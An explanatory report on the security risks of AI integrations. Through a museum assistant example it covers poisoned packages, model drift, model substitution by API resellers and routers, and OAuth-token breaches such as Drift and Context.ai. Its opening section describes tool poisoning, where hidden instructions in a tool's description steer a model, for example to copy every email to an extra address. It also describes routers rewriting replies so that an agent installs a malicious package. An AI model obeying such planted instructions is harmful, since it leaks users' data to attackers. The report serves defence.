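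The company Invariant Labs described this technique in April 2025 and named it tool poisoning. The model may follow the added sentence even if it never calls the calendar tool, because the tool's description is already in the text the model reads. One tool's description can also change how the model uses another tool, for example with an instruction to copy every outgoing email to an extra address.

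People rarely see these descriptions. An agent program may show only the tool's name when it asks for approval, and a tool server can send a different description the next time the agent connects. Users would catch the more obvious attacks if they read the description before approving a tool and the program asked for approval again whenever the description changed. Restricting what the agent can access limits the damage from attacks they miss.

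Attackers can also build the attack into a tool's code. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, a tool server that let agents send email. Its first 15 versions worked as advertised, but the next added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer.

### Pinning and publishing controls

A system pinned to an earlier version of LiteLLM would not have installed either malicious release until somebody changed the version. But pinning a version number gives incomplete protection, because a PyPI release can contain several files, and maintainers used to be able to add new ones to old releases. Willison quotes PyPI's July 2026 announcement that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no attack that had added files this way.

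A lockfile with hashes closes the gap, because the package manager calculates the hash of each file it downloads and refuses any file whose hash does not match the one in the lockfile. PyPI warns that "pip freeze", a popular command for listing installed packages, does not produce a proper lockfile because it records only names and versions.

Labels on GitHub and container registries are even less reliable, since their owners can move them. When TeamPCP poisoned Trivy, it redirected 75 of the 76 version labels of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub. A project that had pinned the component to any of those 75 would have received the malicious code. In October, LiteLLM's "main-stable" image label also pointed to the compromised version for a while. Pinning to a hash avoids this, but it has to cover the tools in the build pipeline too, since LiteLLM was compromised through its own scanner.

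Registries and maintainers can make it harder to publish in someone else's name. PyPI has required a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, since the start of 2024. Its Trusted Publishers system replaces permanent publishing keys with ones that expire quickly. PyPI's signed records also let users check whether a release came from the project's usual pipeline. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after March.

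These measures would have made the March attack much harder, but they did little against an attacker who controlled the GitHub accounts behind the pipeline. The attacker could use the stolen GitHub tokens without a second proof of identity, because the owner had already given it when creating them.

### Waiting before installing a new release

A package manager can also refuse any release younger than a set age, such as three days in PyPI's example. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown. It gives researchers time to find malware before most people install it.

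Waiting a day before installing new releases would have protected users from three recent attacks on PyPI. PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM releases in March after 2 hours 32 minutes and the October one after 1 hour 44 minutes. Malicious versions of Telnyx, a package compromised in the same campaign as the March releases, stayed available for 3 hours 42 minutes.

The benefit depends on how often a system updates. If the museum installed the newest LiteLLM once a day at a random time, it had about an 11% chance of installing it during the March window (2.5 hours out of 24). With one update a month, the chance was about 0.4%. A pipeline that reinstalled everything each hour was almost certain to get the malware.

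Three attacks on popular packages are weak evidence about attacks that stay hidden longer. The xz backdoor was public for about five weeks before Freund found it, and SolarWinds' customers ran the altered Orion software for months. The cloned skills were harmless until they had built up a following, so waiting after their first release would not have helped, and the wait would have to restart with every change.

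Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. When the Log4j flaw became public, attackers started looking for vulnerable servers within hours, so an operator who held back the fix for three days would have been exposed throughout. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update packages automatically, skip the wait by default for security fixes. They identify these fixes from published advisories, so an attacker cannot bypass the wait just by describing a malicious release as urgent.

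With that exception, waiting a few days seems well worth it for most operators, who lose little by getting a new feature on Thursday instead of Monday. The remaining drawback is that the wait also delays some fixes that appear in ordinary releases before anyone publishes an advisory.

Even if everybody waited to install new packages, security companies could still discover malware, because they scan packages as they appear. Machluf reported the October release 27 minutes after it reached PyPI, and reports from trusted researchers triggered the automatic block on Telnyx. But waiting could leave some malware undiscovered, since FutureSearch found the March attack only because the malware crashed a computer.

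Pinning and waiting both require a file the operator can keep. If the calendar tool runs on its developer's computers, the museum has no file to pin, and the developer can change the tool between one visitor's question and the next.

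## What can go wrong with a model reached through someone else's API?

An operator that uses a model through an API sees only the text it sends and the text that comes back. The supplier can replace the model or change its settings, the computers it runs on and any hidden instructions added to each request. If a museum's hosted translation model suddenly gets worse, the museum has only the model's answers to help it work out why.

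### The GPT-4 study of 2023

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse since its release that March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. One task was to decide, thinking step by step, whether each of 1,000 whole numbers was prime; half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as random guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

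Those figures come from a revised version of the study. The first version tested only primes, and Gizmodo reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from nearly 100% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model could score perfectly on such a test by always answering "prime". They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The March version often listed the possible divisors without trying any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the study did not show a loss of ability.

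The revised test partly addresses this objection. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on it, so the March version must have recognised many of the composites. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and more than half of such numbers are even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors. The March version probably recognised composites with small factors and guessed on the rest.

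The June result still looks like a change in behaviour. The June version answered "composite" about 99% of the time and no longer showed its reasoning, so the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The March version had scored only 59.6% without the instruction to think step by step, so much of the fall came from the June version no longer following that instruction.

A change in a model's behaviour can break a product even if the model is as capable as before. In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programming answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the June version had started to add text around the code, and that the study did not check whether the code itself was correct. A person could have copied out the code, but software that ran each answer exactly as it arrived would have failed nine times out of ten, up from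 about half the time. Similarly, if the museum's translation model started to open every reply with "Here is your translation", visitors would see the extra sentence every time, even if the translations were all correct.

### Dated versions and retirement

Chen and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4, labeled by date, that OpenAI was offering through its API at the same time. Developers could therefore have avoided the drop in GPT-4's score by naming the March version in their programs.

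Naming a dated version takes almost no effort at first, since the operator only has to put a longer model name in its settings. It takes more work when the supplier retires that version and the operator has to move to another. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months, which made it hard to build reliable products on them.

When a provider retires a model version, the length of notice matters as much as the retirement date. If a museum that uses the model for translation needs six weeks to test a replacement and rewrite its prompts, a month's notice leaves it with two weeks of either no translations or untested ones. Retirement terms can change, so an operator should record the date for each version it uses and start testing the successor as soon as it appears. This means paying to run both versions for a while.

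### Quality faults at the supplier

A dated model version keeps the weights the same, but the supplier can still make mistakes in the software that runs them. In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only in late August. It found three separate infrastructure faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system pick lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

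*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that the routing fault affected up to 16% of requests. Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had countermeasures in place for all three faults by 12 September. Anthropic denies ever lowering a model's quality to cope with demand.

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated changes to the product were the cause. One, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because the screen seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. Another, on 16 April, added an instruction to give shorter answers. Combined with other changes to the prompt, this instruction made the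 code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. Anthropic explains that each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

The 2026 changes did not alter the weights or the API, so they did not affect operators that called the models directly. An operator that buys a finished product built on a model is exposed to more changes, because the product's maker can also change the prompts and settings.

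In both cases, the supplier started investigating after users complained. The supplier is also the source of both accounts and has the only complete logs, so outsiders cannot confirm its denial about demand. Still, the published causes are errors of a kind that occur in any large computer service, and they can produce the same symptoms as deliberate cost-cutting.

### Cheaper models under the same name

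A supplier has a financial motive to run a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of replacing a Llama model with 405 billion weights with a 70-billion-weight version, or with a compressed copy of the original. A dishonest supplier could also try to recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

Substitution is harder to detect if it affects only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that such partial substitution isn't visible in any single response. Suppose the real model gets 99% of a set of questions right and the substitute gets 60%. If the supplier sends one request in ten to the substitute, the overall score drops by only about four points.

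*API-TAIL* measures how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it, and counts the unusually surprising ones. The tester needs to generate responses from a genuine copy of the model to set the threshold, so the method suits models that anyone can download.

Another method needs only the text of the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, which repeatedly asks a model for random digits or coin tosses. Models are poor at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits. IRIS records the biases of the genuine model and of likely substitutes, then compares them with the output of the service under test. When a substitute answered 30% of requests, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged services using only the genuine model 1.7% of the time. These rates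 apply only to pairs of models whose biases differ enough to tell apart.

IRIS also found differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between providers that offered the same model. The researchers attribute these to compression and to variation in how each provider's software does the arithmetic. Detecting a difference therefore does not prove that anyone is cheating, although a customer who paid for the full model may reasonably object to a compressed one.

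### Routers and resellers

Many operators reach a model through a router, which does much the same job as the museum's gateway library but runs on another company's computers. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use routers to manage their keys, cut costs, switch between models and have a fallback when one fails. Some routers resell access at a discount or in countries the original supplier does not serve.

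A reseller may not supply the model it advertises. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 undocumented resellers whose addresses appeared in 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three resellers, using a method that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. The method was right 96% of the time in a trial with known models. In 11 of the 24 tests, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

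In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. These four don't look like cost-cutting and may instead be due to careless labelling or errors in the test.

A model could pass the identity test and still answer poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but it averaged about 37% there on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The three resellers' scores were almost identical, which could mean they bought access from the same source or that something in the test affected all of them alike. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

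Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial routers with questions on mathematics, science, geography and recent events. They trained classifiers to recognise each model by features such as the length and correctness of its reasoning. The classifier for GPT-5 recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own API. At the nine routers that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97% of the answers, and less than half at three of them. Most routers charged their published prices for GPT-4o, but one charged 63% more than its published prices and reported usage implied.

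In the most recent test, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 routers that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. They asked each question five times and compared the routers' scores with those from the official API. Seven of the ten routers that charged less than the official price had scores significantly different from the official API's on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more.

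A gap that large between cheap and other routers would arise about 7% of the time if price made no difference, so the link with price is plausible but unproven. The researchers also did not choose the routers at random. The worst results are harder to dismiss. One cheap router answered 41% of the Claude questions correctly, while the official API got them all right, and the router was just as far behind when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.

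Other routers changed between the two rounds. One that charged the official price matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round but fell 25 points behind in the second. A cheap router that had trailed by 24 points almost caught up. A router can also pass the test while substituting models. In simulations where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna answered a quarter of the requests for Astra, the test flagged the substitution only 4% of the time.

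Wu and colleagues also checked what the routers charged for. Suppliers bill by the token, and five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. At the one router where the researchers could compare these reports with account balances, the customer paid for the extra tokens. The router might have added long instructions of its own to each request or inflated the count, and the customer cannot tell which.

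A router can also tamper with the answers. The operator's connection is encrypted only as far as the router, which can read and rewrite everything that passes through. If an agent asks a model how to install a library, the router could replace the library's name in the reply with that of a malicious package, and the agent might install it. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers and found nine that inserted malicious code. Seventeen routers used cloud keys the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted account. No model supplier gives operators a cryptographic way to check that an answer arrived unaltered.

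Wu and colleagues found no confirmed cases of inserted code in 3,332 responses, but this does not contradict that result. If 2% of routers insert code, a sample of 20 routers will include none of these about two-thirds of the time. Some malicious routers also act only under particular conditions, which a harmless test request might not meet.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the router's software in a sealed part of the processor, so that the operator's program can verify it before sending anything. This check would show that the router passes messages on unchanged, but not which model the supplier runs. Few operators can insist on such a design today. Most would do better to buy access from the model's supplier, or from a cloud company the supplier names as a distributor, even though it costs more.

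### Scheduled tests

An operator can look for changes by sending the same questions to the model every week and comparing the scores. The number of questions determines how small a change it can detect. Suppose the museum's translation model scored 90% last month and 85% today. If each run used *n* questions, and the museum treats the two runs as independent samples, the standard comparison is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n),

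where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and p is their average, here 0.875. The result, z, gives the size of the drop relative to the differences that chance usually produces. Chance alone gives a z beyond 1.96 in either direction about one time in 20. With 400 questions per run, z is about 2.1, so the model has probably changed. With 100 questions, z is about 1.1, and the museum could easily see such a drop when nothing had changed.

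If both runs use the same questions, the museum can learn more by counting the ones whose result changed. Suppose 30 of the 400 questions went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right. The score has still fallen by five points, but z, now calculated from only the 40 changed results, rises to (30 − 10)/√40, or about 3.2.

A weekly test with a threshold of one in 20 will raise two or three false alarms a year, so the museum should repeat a failed test before it acts. Chishti and colleagues found that the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in the next.

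An average score can hide the failures that matter most. A drop of five percentage points on a 400-question test means 20 fewer right answers, which could be scattered across every topic or could be all 20 questions about closing times. Chishti and colleagues therefore suggest grouping the questions by risk and setting a separate pass mark for each group. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, but every answer that another program will read must be in the right format. Someone must review any update that misses a pass mark before it goes into use.

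Their own trial was small, with 25 prompts entered by hand. In one case, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suggest Anthropic had silently changed something, but ordinary variation between answers could also explain it.

An operator can use pass marks to reject a new version only if it can keep using the old one. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the test detects the change after users have begun receiving its answers, up to a week later on the museum's schedule. Running 400 test questions a week would add about 6% to the museum's bill if visitors ask 1,000 questions a day. Writing the questions and judging the translations would probably cost more than running the test.

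### Outages, second suppliers and fallback modes

A hosted model can also stop working. Suppose the assistant needs the translation model, the calendar tool and the museum's web host to answer a foreign visitor, and each is up 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are up about 98.5% of the time (0.995³). The assistant is then down for about 11 hours a month, even though each service is down for less than four.

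| Arrangement | Time up | Time down in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| One service | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| Three services, all needed | 98.5% | 10.7 hours |
| Three services, one of which has a backup | 99.0% | 7.2 hours |
| Three services, each with a backup | 99.99% | About 3 minutes |

The last two rows assume that each backup is also up 99.5% of the time, fails independently and takes over at once. Two suppliers that rent computers from the same cloud company may go down together, in which case the second adds little. A reseller is a poor backup, since four of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished their paper.

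A second supplier adds work as well as a subscription fee. The museum has to write and test prompts for both models, keep a second set of keys safe, and regularly send some requests to the backup to check that it still works. Switching also changes the model that visitors use, so the answers they get may change in ways that the museum would have called a fault if the first supplier had caused them. Some routers switch automatically. An operator that allows this should record which model the router reports for each answer, although it can't verify that the report is correct.

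For the museum, a basic fallback mode is probably better value. When the assistant fails, the website could show a plain page with the opening hours, a map of the lifts and a telephone number, in five or six languages that a translator has checked. The page costs little to make, but staff have to update it whenever the hours change, or it will mislead visitors.

An automatic switch to that page would cover outages but not a decline in quality, because a model that translates badly can still respond on time. Staff therefore also need a way to turn the assistant off by hand, and someone with the authority to do so needs to be available outside working hours.

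## Why does risk remain when an integration handles no sensitive data?

New Zealand's NCSC warns that a weakness in any component of an AI system may let an attacker damage the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The museum's assistant holds only public facts, such as opening hours and information about lifts, so nobody would be harmed if they were stolen. A manager might therefore approve its components with little checking, but this would overlook the risks to integrity and availability. Confidentiality may also be at risk, because "no sensitive data" usually describes what people meant to give a component, which may be much less than the component can read.

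### What the question about data leaves out

A reviewer needs to know what data an integration receives, but also what it is authorized to do, where its code runs, what its outputs influence, what stops working if it fails, and what it could access or collect later.

An integration's authority often takes the form of a token. Many online services use a system called OAuth, in which a user clicks "Allow" and the integration's supplier receives a token that lets its program act in the user's account without the password. Someone who steals the token can do whatever its permissions allow, even if the user only wanted help with a calendar.

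A library has the permissions of the program that loads it, so the risk depends on where the code runs. The malicious LiteLLM releases could steal cloud keys stored on the same computers, even though nobody had given those keys to LiteLLM. In 2026, a compromised version of Axios, a developer tool, ran in one of OpenAI's automated build workflows and may have exposed the material the company uses to sign its Mac apps. OpenAI found no evidence that the attack had exposed user data or that anyone had misused the signing material. It still had to revoke the signing certificate, after which macOS would block new downloads and launches of apps signed with it.

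An integration with no keys or secrets can still do harm if people or programs act on what it returns. The harm depends on what they do with the output and whether anyone checks it first. A wrong closing time could waste a visitor's journey, while a similar error in a hospital's dosage tool could injure a patient. If a program acts on the output without human review, anyone who controls the output can control what the program does, such as where it sends a payment.

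How much an operator depends on a component is determined more by how the operator has set up its service than by the component itself. A translation model that is a convenience on a museum's website can be essential to an emergency helpline.

After an integration is approved, someone can add a permission, connect it to another system, or start entering information that its designers never expected.

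### The museum's assistant, component by component

| Component | What it receives | What the data question misses | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | Visitors' questions and the day's facts | It writes every answer under the museum's name | False or abusive answers, such as directing a wheelchair user to a lift that is out of order |
| Gateway library | Text passing between the models | It runs on the server, where it can read the cloud keys | Stolen keys, a large bill, a route into the museum's other systems |
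| Translation model | Questions and answers in other languages | Staff cannot check languages they do not read, and the supplier controls updates | Misleading translations, a link to a fake ticket shop, an outage for foreign visitors |
| Calendar tool | Dates and event names | Its description and its replies become part of the model's input | Wrong hours, a fraudulent booking link, instructions that steer the model |
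| Server | All the text above, and the cloud keys | The museum's whole share of the system runs on it | Stolen keys, or an outage of the entire assistant |

An attacker could cause every harm in the last column without learning anything confidential about a visitor. The fraudulent link may be the easiest to arrange, because the attacker only has to change one line of text. Visitors who pay for tickets that do not exist will probably blame the museum, whose website sent them there.

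A stolen key can lead to a large bill. If each translated question costs the museum 0.2 cents, 1,000 questions a day cost about $60 a month. Someone who steals the key on a Friday evening and sends 20 requests a second for 60 hours will have made 4.32 million requests by Monday morning. Those requests would cost $8,640, as much as 12 years of normal use. A spending limit on the account would prevent most of this loss.

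The harm a thief can do with the cloud keys depends on what else the keys give access to. If the museum keeps its ticket shop and membership list in the same cloud account, the thief can reach thousands of people's addresses even though the assistant never handled personal data. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, describes a similar attack that began with malicious packages in May 2026. The company replaced a significant number of its access tokens but missed one, and the attackers used it to get into its code repositories. Five days after first detecting the attack, the company received a ransom demand and refused to pay.

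The gateway library therefore needs closer review than the museum's other outside software, though visitors never see it and it contains no model. If the small language model's file is safe to load and the model has no agent tools beyond the calendar, the worst it can do is give bad answers. It looks riskier than the library because visitors interact with it.

### The Drift chatbot, August 2025

Companies put Drift, an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, on their websites so visitors could contact them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift this way, and the chatbot was connected to Salesforce, where Cloudflare keeps its customer support records (Cloudflare, 2025).

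Salesloft's *Trust Center* traces the attack to the company's GitHub account, which the intruder used between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected the chatbot to its customers' other systems. According to SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), the intruder could move from the GitHub account to the cloud environment because Salesloft kept the secrets for deploying software to its cloud on GitHub.

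From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, as Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

At Cloudflare, the attacker spent several days learning how the records were organised, then copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare does not ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but some do so while trying to solve a problem. When the company searched the stolen text, it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

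The attacker seems to have wanted credentials like these. Larsen and colleagues found that after exporting the data, the attacker searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A chatbot for contacting the sales team had become a possible way into the systems of its owner's customers.

SpecterOps suggests that most companies saw Drift as just another approved app and did not realise that the security of their Salesforce records now depended on Salesloft's cloud.

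The security company Sophos also used Drift, but without a direct connection to Salesforce. In its *Advisory* (2025), dated 3 September, Sophos said it was confident that its Salesforce records were unaffected. The only exposure it had found was of limited support data about 20 customers, held in another company's system. Both companies used the same chatbot during the same attack, so the missing connection is the most likely reason that Sophos lost so much less, although a comparison of two companies cannot prove it.

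Leaving a system unconnected protects only that system. The software company Elastic found its Salesforce records untouched, but one of its email accounts was exposed through a separate Drift email integration.

The attack also caused an outage. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September to make it more secure. It restored the basic chat service on 16 September, but some connections to other systems were still down. For those 11 days, customers had no Drift chatbot on their websites, whether or not they had lost any data.

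### Vercel and Context.ai, 2026

Context.ai offered a self-service workspace where AI agents helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. An optional feature let the agents act in a user's other applications. Context.ai (2026) reports that at least one employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All" when the tool asked for permissions.

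In March 2026, Context.ai detected an intruder in its cloud environment. In April, it concluded that the intruder had probably stolen some users' OAuth tokens and used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's email and document system. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached the company's internal systems and read some customers' environment variables.

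Environment variables are settings that a program reads while it runs, and many of them are keys or passwords. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The attacker could read only the unmarked variables, which Vercel calls "non-sensitive". But a customer who overlooked the setting could have a database password among them. Vercel told customers to replace any API keys, database passwords or signing keys stored in unmarked variables.

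The tool was meant to make slides and spreadsheets, but the attacker gained a route to the secrets of another company's customers. Vercel says this affected a limited subset of its customers and a small number of additional accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October.

Both companies have reputations to protect, but their accounts agree on the main steps. Context.ai describes its own part more cautiously and points out that Vercel's settings seem to have let an employee grant such broad access.

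A review of Vercel's suppliers would probably have missed the tool, because Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai. One employee had signed up for it on their own. A list of the applications with access to the company's Google accounts would have been more useful than a list of what it had bought. ETSI requires operators to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. An up-to-date inventory would cover a tool like this one.

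### Mixpanel and the uses of harmless data

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics service, to see how people used its API website. On 8 November 2025, Mixpanel detected a campaign of fraudulent text messages, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. An attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset about some of OpenAI's users.

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the dataset may have contained names, email addresses, rough locations, browsers and operating systems, referring websites, and account identification numbers. The dataset contained no passwords, keys, payment details or conversations. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned users about fraudulent messages, but did not advise anyone to change a password or replace a key.

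In the Mixpanel case, the attacker gained only the kind of data that the integration was meant to handle. Names and email addresses are personal data, so "no sensitive data" would not have been quite true, but a reviewer who looked only at the data would have predicted the harm fairly well. Mixpanel is a counterexample to Drift because the integration failed without giving the attacker a way into anything else.

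The stolen details were still more useful in combination. Many people's email addresses are public, and so is the fact that OpenAI has an API. But a list that links an address to a name, a city and an OpenAI account number lets a fraudster write a believable message about a billing problem to someone who has an account. New Zealand's NCSC therefore advises organisations to consider what other information someone could derive from their data.

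Combining facts can also identify people whose names appear nowhere in the data. The museum's answers are public, but its visitors' questions are not, and the translation supplier receives many of them. Suppose someone steals the supplier's logs and finds a question in Polish about wheelchair access next Sunday. In a town of 100,000 people, perhaps one in 20 speaks Polish at home, which leaves 5,000. If one in 100 of those uses a wheelchair, 50 remain, and if one in 50 of them plans to visit that day, the thief has identified one person and knows they will be away from home on Sunday. A real estimate would be less exact, because such facts are rarely independent and the visitor may come from out of town. But each added fact reduces the number of people who could have asked the question, even when none of the facts looks sensitive on its own.

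### The Binance theft, October 2026

Attackers used seemingly minor information to steal $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, one of the company's wallet engineers used a search engine to look for a developer tool, and the one he downloaded was compromised. The company noticed the infection, gave him a new computer and reset his credentials. By then, the attackers had learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

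The attackers then approached a second engineer, who wanted to change jobs. Someone posing as a project director at a fictitious company wrote to him in September, and after several interviews he downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. They stole the money nine days later.

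Even if Binance reset a password, the attackers would still know who worked with whom. The order of events in Constantin's account suggests, but does not prove, that they chose the second engineer because of what they had learned from the first.

The AI tool in the Binance theft is a poor test of whether outside integrations are safe because it was Binance's own, as a security expert stresses in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. The developer tool from June, also part of the theft, is a better example. It did not need access to customer data to be dangerous, because it ran on the computer of someone whose job would interest an attacker.

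### How an integration's scope grows after approval

A review describes an integration on one day, and the integration may change a lot within a year. Binance's co-chief executive said in November that the company had loosened some employees' permissions during its push to adopt AI in 2026 and would tighten them again, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). There is the same pressure to loosen permissions for software, because a tool with broad access is easier to set up and fails less often.

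At the museum, the risk might grow over a few months without anyone making a bad decision. In spring, a manager approves the calendar tool because it only reads public opening hours. In summer, the events team lets it write to the staff calendar so that it can add tours. In autumn, a contractor moves the membership database onto the assistant's server to save on hosting, which puts several thousand home addresses on the same server as the gateway library. Nobody has updated the tool or the library, so a process that reviews only new versions would not detect these changes.

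ETSI addresses part of this problem by requiring developers and operators to deal with the security risks of every new setting or configuration option. It also requires them to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of those permissions. The first rule would cover the change to the staff calendar, but it might not cover moving the database to the server, since that changes no setting in the assistant. An approval is safer if it records the conditions it relies on, such as "reads public hours only" and "no personal data on this server", so that anyone who later wants to change one of them has to request a new approval.

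### The case for starting with the data

Reviewers have good reason to ask about data sensitivity first, because most people can answer the question without technical training, and the theft of personal data is a common, serious harm that nobody can undo. A reviewer can see within a minute that an integration handling medical records deserves a full review.

Full reviews also take too long to carry out on every integration. If each took three working days, an organisation with 200 integrations would need 600 days, or nearly three years of one person's time. If a half-hour check can safely clear three quarters of them, the total falls to about 163 days, and reviewers can spend most of that time on integrations that could do real damage. Long reviews can also lead employees to bypass them. Someone who expects to wait three weeks for permission to use a slide-making tool may sign up without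 asking.

Official guidance allows operators to economise on controls. ETSI requires an assessment of every external component but lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls. New Zealand's NCSC also lets organisations decide which measures to prioritise.

One could object that the cases above show only that people ask the data question badly. Drift could read support records, and Context.ai's tool could get into an employee's Google account, so a reviewer who asked what data each tool could read, instead of what it was for, would have flagged both. This objection is largely right about those two cases, and asking the better question would improve reviews.

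Asking whether an integration handles sensitive data is a good way to find integrations that need a full review, but a "no" is not enough to excuse an integration from one. The question would not have helped with Axios or LiteLLM, whose users had no reason to think of them as handling data at all. It also doesn't cover a mistranslated safety notice, a fraudulent link or an 11-day outage. Asking a few more questions at the start would take only minutes, even where a full review would be too much work.

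### A triage rule

A better first check adds authority, influence and dependence.

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Data | Would anyone come to harm if everything the integration can read or receive became public? |
| Authority | Can the integration use a key, run code on a computer that holds keys or private data, or change anything in another system? |
| Influence | Do people or programs act on its output before anyone checks it? |
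| Dependence | Would something important stop if it disappeared for two weeks? |

If all four answers are "no", the integration gets a light review. A "yes" on data, influence or dependence calls for a closer look at that subject. A "yes" on authority calls for a full review, because somebody who controls a powerful key can often cause the other kinds of harm too. "Don't know" counts as "yes". Almost every API connection needs a key, so a key that works only for the integration's own service and has a low spending limit can count as a "no".

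The answers are no longer valid once a permission, a connection or the use of the output changes, so somebody has to ask the questions again. For most integrations, this should be quick.

Under this rule, the museum's gateway library gets a full review. The translation model does not need one if its key has a spending limit, but it does need a closer look at what visitors reveal in their questions and at who checks the translations. The calendar tool, as first approved, needs a check of its influence on the model, which acts on the tool's replies and description. Once the tool can write to the staff calendar, it needs a full review too.

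The two-week period in the dependence question is a judgement based on Drift's 11 days offline, and an emergency service should choose a much shorter period. The cases also cannot show how many dangerous integrations the rule would miss, because they became public only after something had gone wrong.

Some integrations carry little risk. For example, a museum's web editor might use an outside model to suggest headlines. Once an exhibition page is public, the publishing program sends the page's text to the model, which returns five shorter titles. The editor can use one, rewrite it or ignore them all. The program shows the titles as plain text, so any links or code in them would be inactive. The museum installs no software from the supplier, and the API key works only for this service, with a spending limit of $10 a month. If the supplier closes, the editor can go back to writing headlines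 alone.

A light review of this integration could take half an hour. A reviewer confirms that the program sends only published pages, tests the spending limit, and records who owns the integration and what would end its approval. Approval would end if the program sent the text of an unannounced exhibition or if the museum published the model's titles without involving the editor.

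## What should be required of suppliers, and what does the law require?

An operator can test a component, but usually only the supplier knows how the component was made, who can change it and how long support will last. The law requires some suppliers to share part of this information. Otherwise, operators get only what suppliers publish or agree by contract to share.

### The European standard

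ETSI's standard EN 304 223 sets minimum security requirements for AI models and systems. It is based on the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) offered to ETSI as a starting point.

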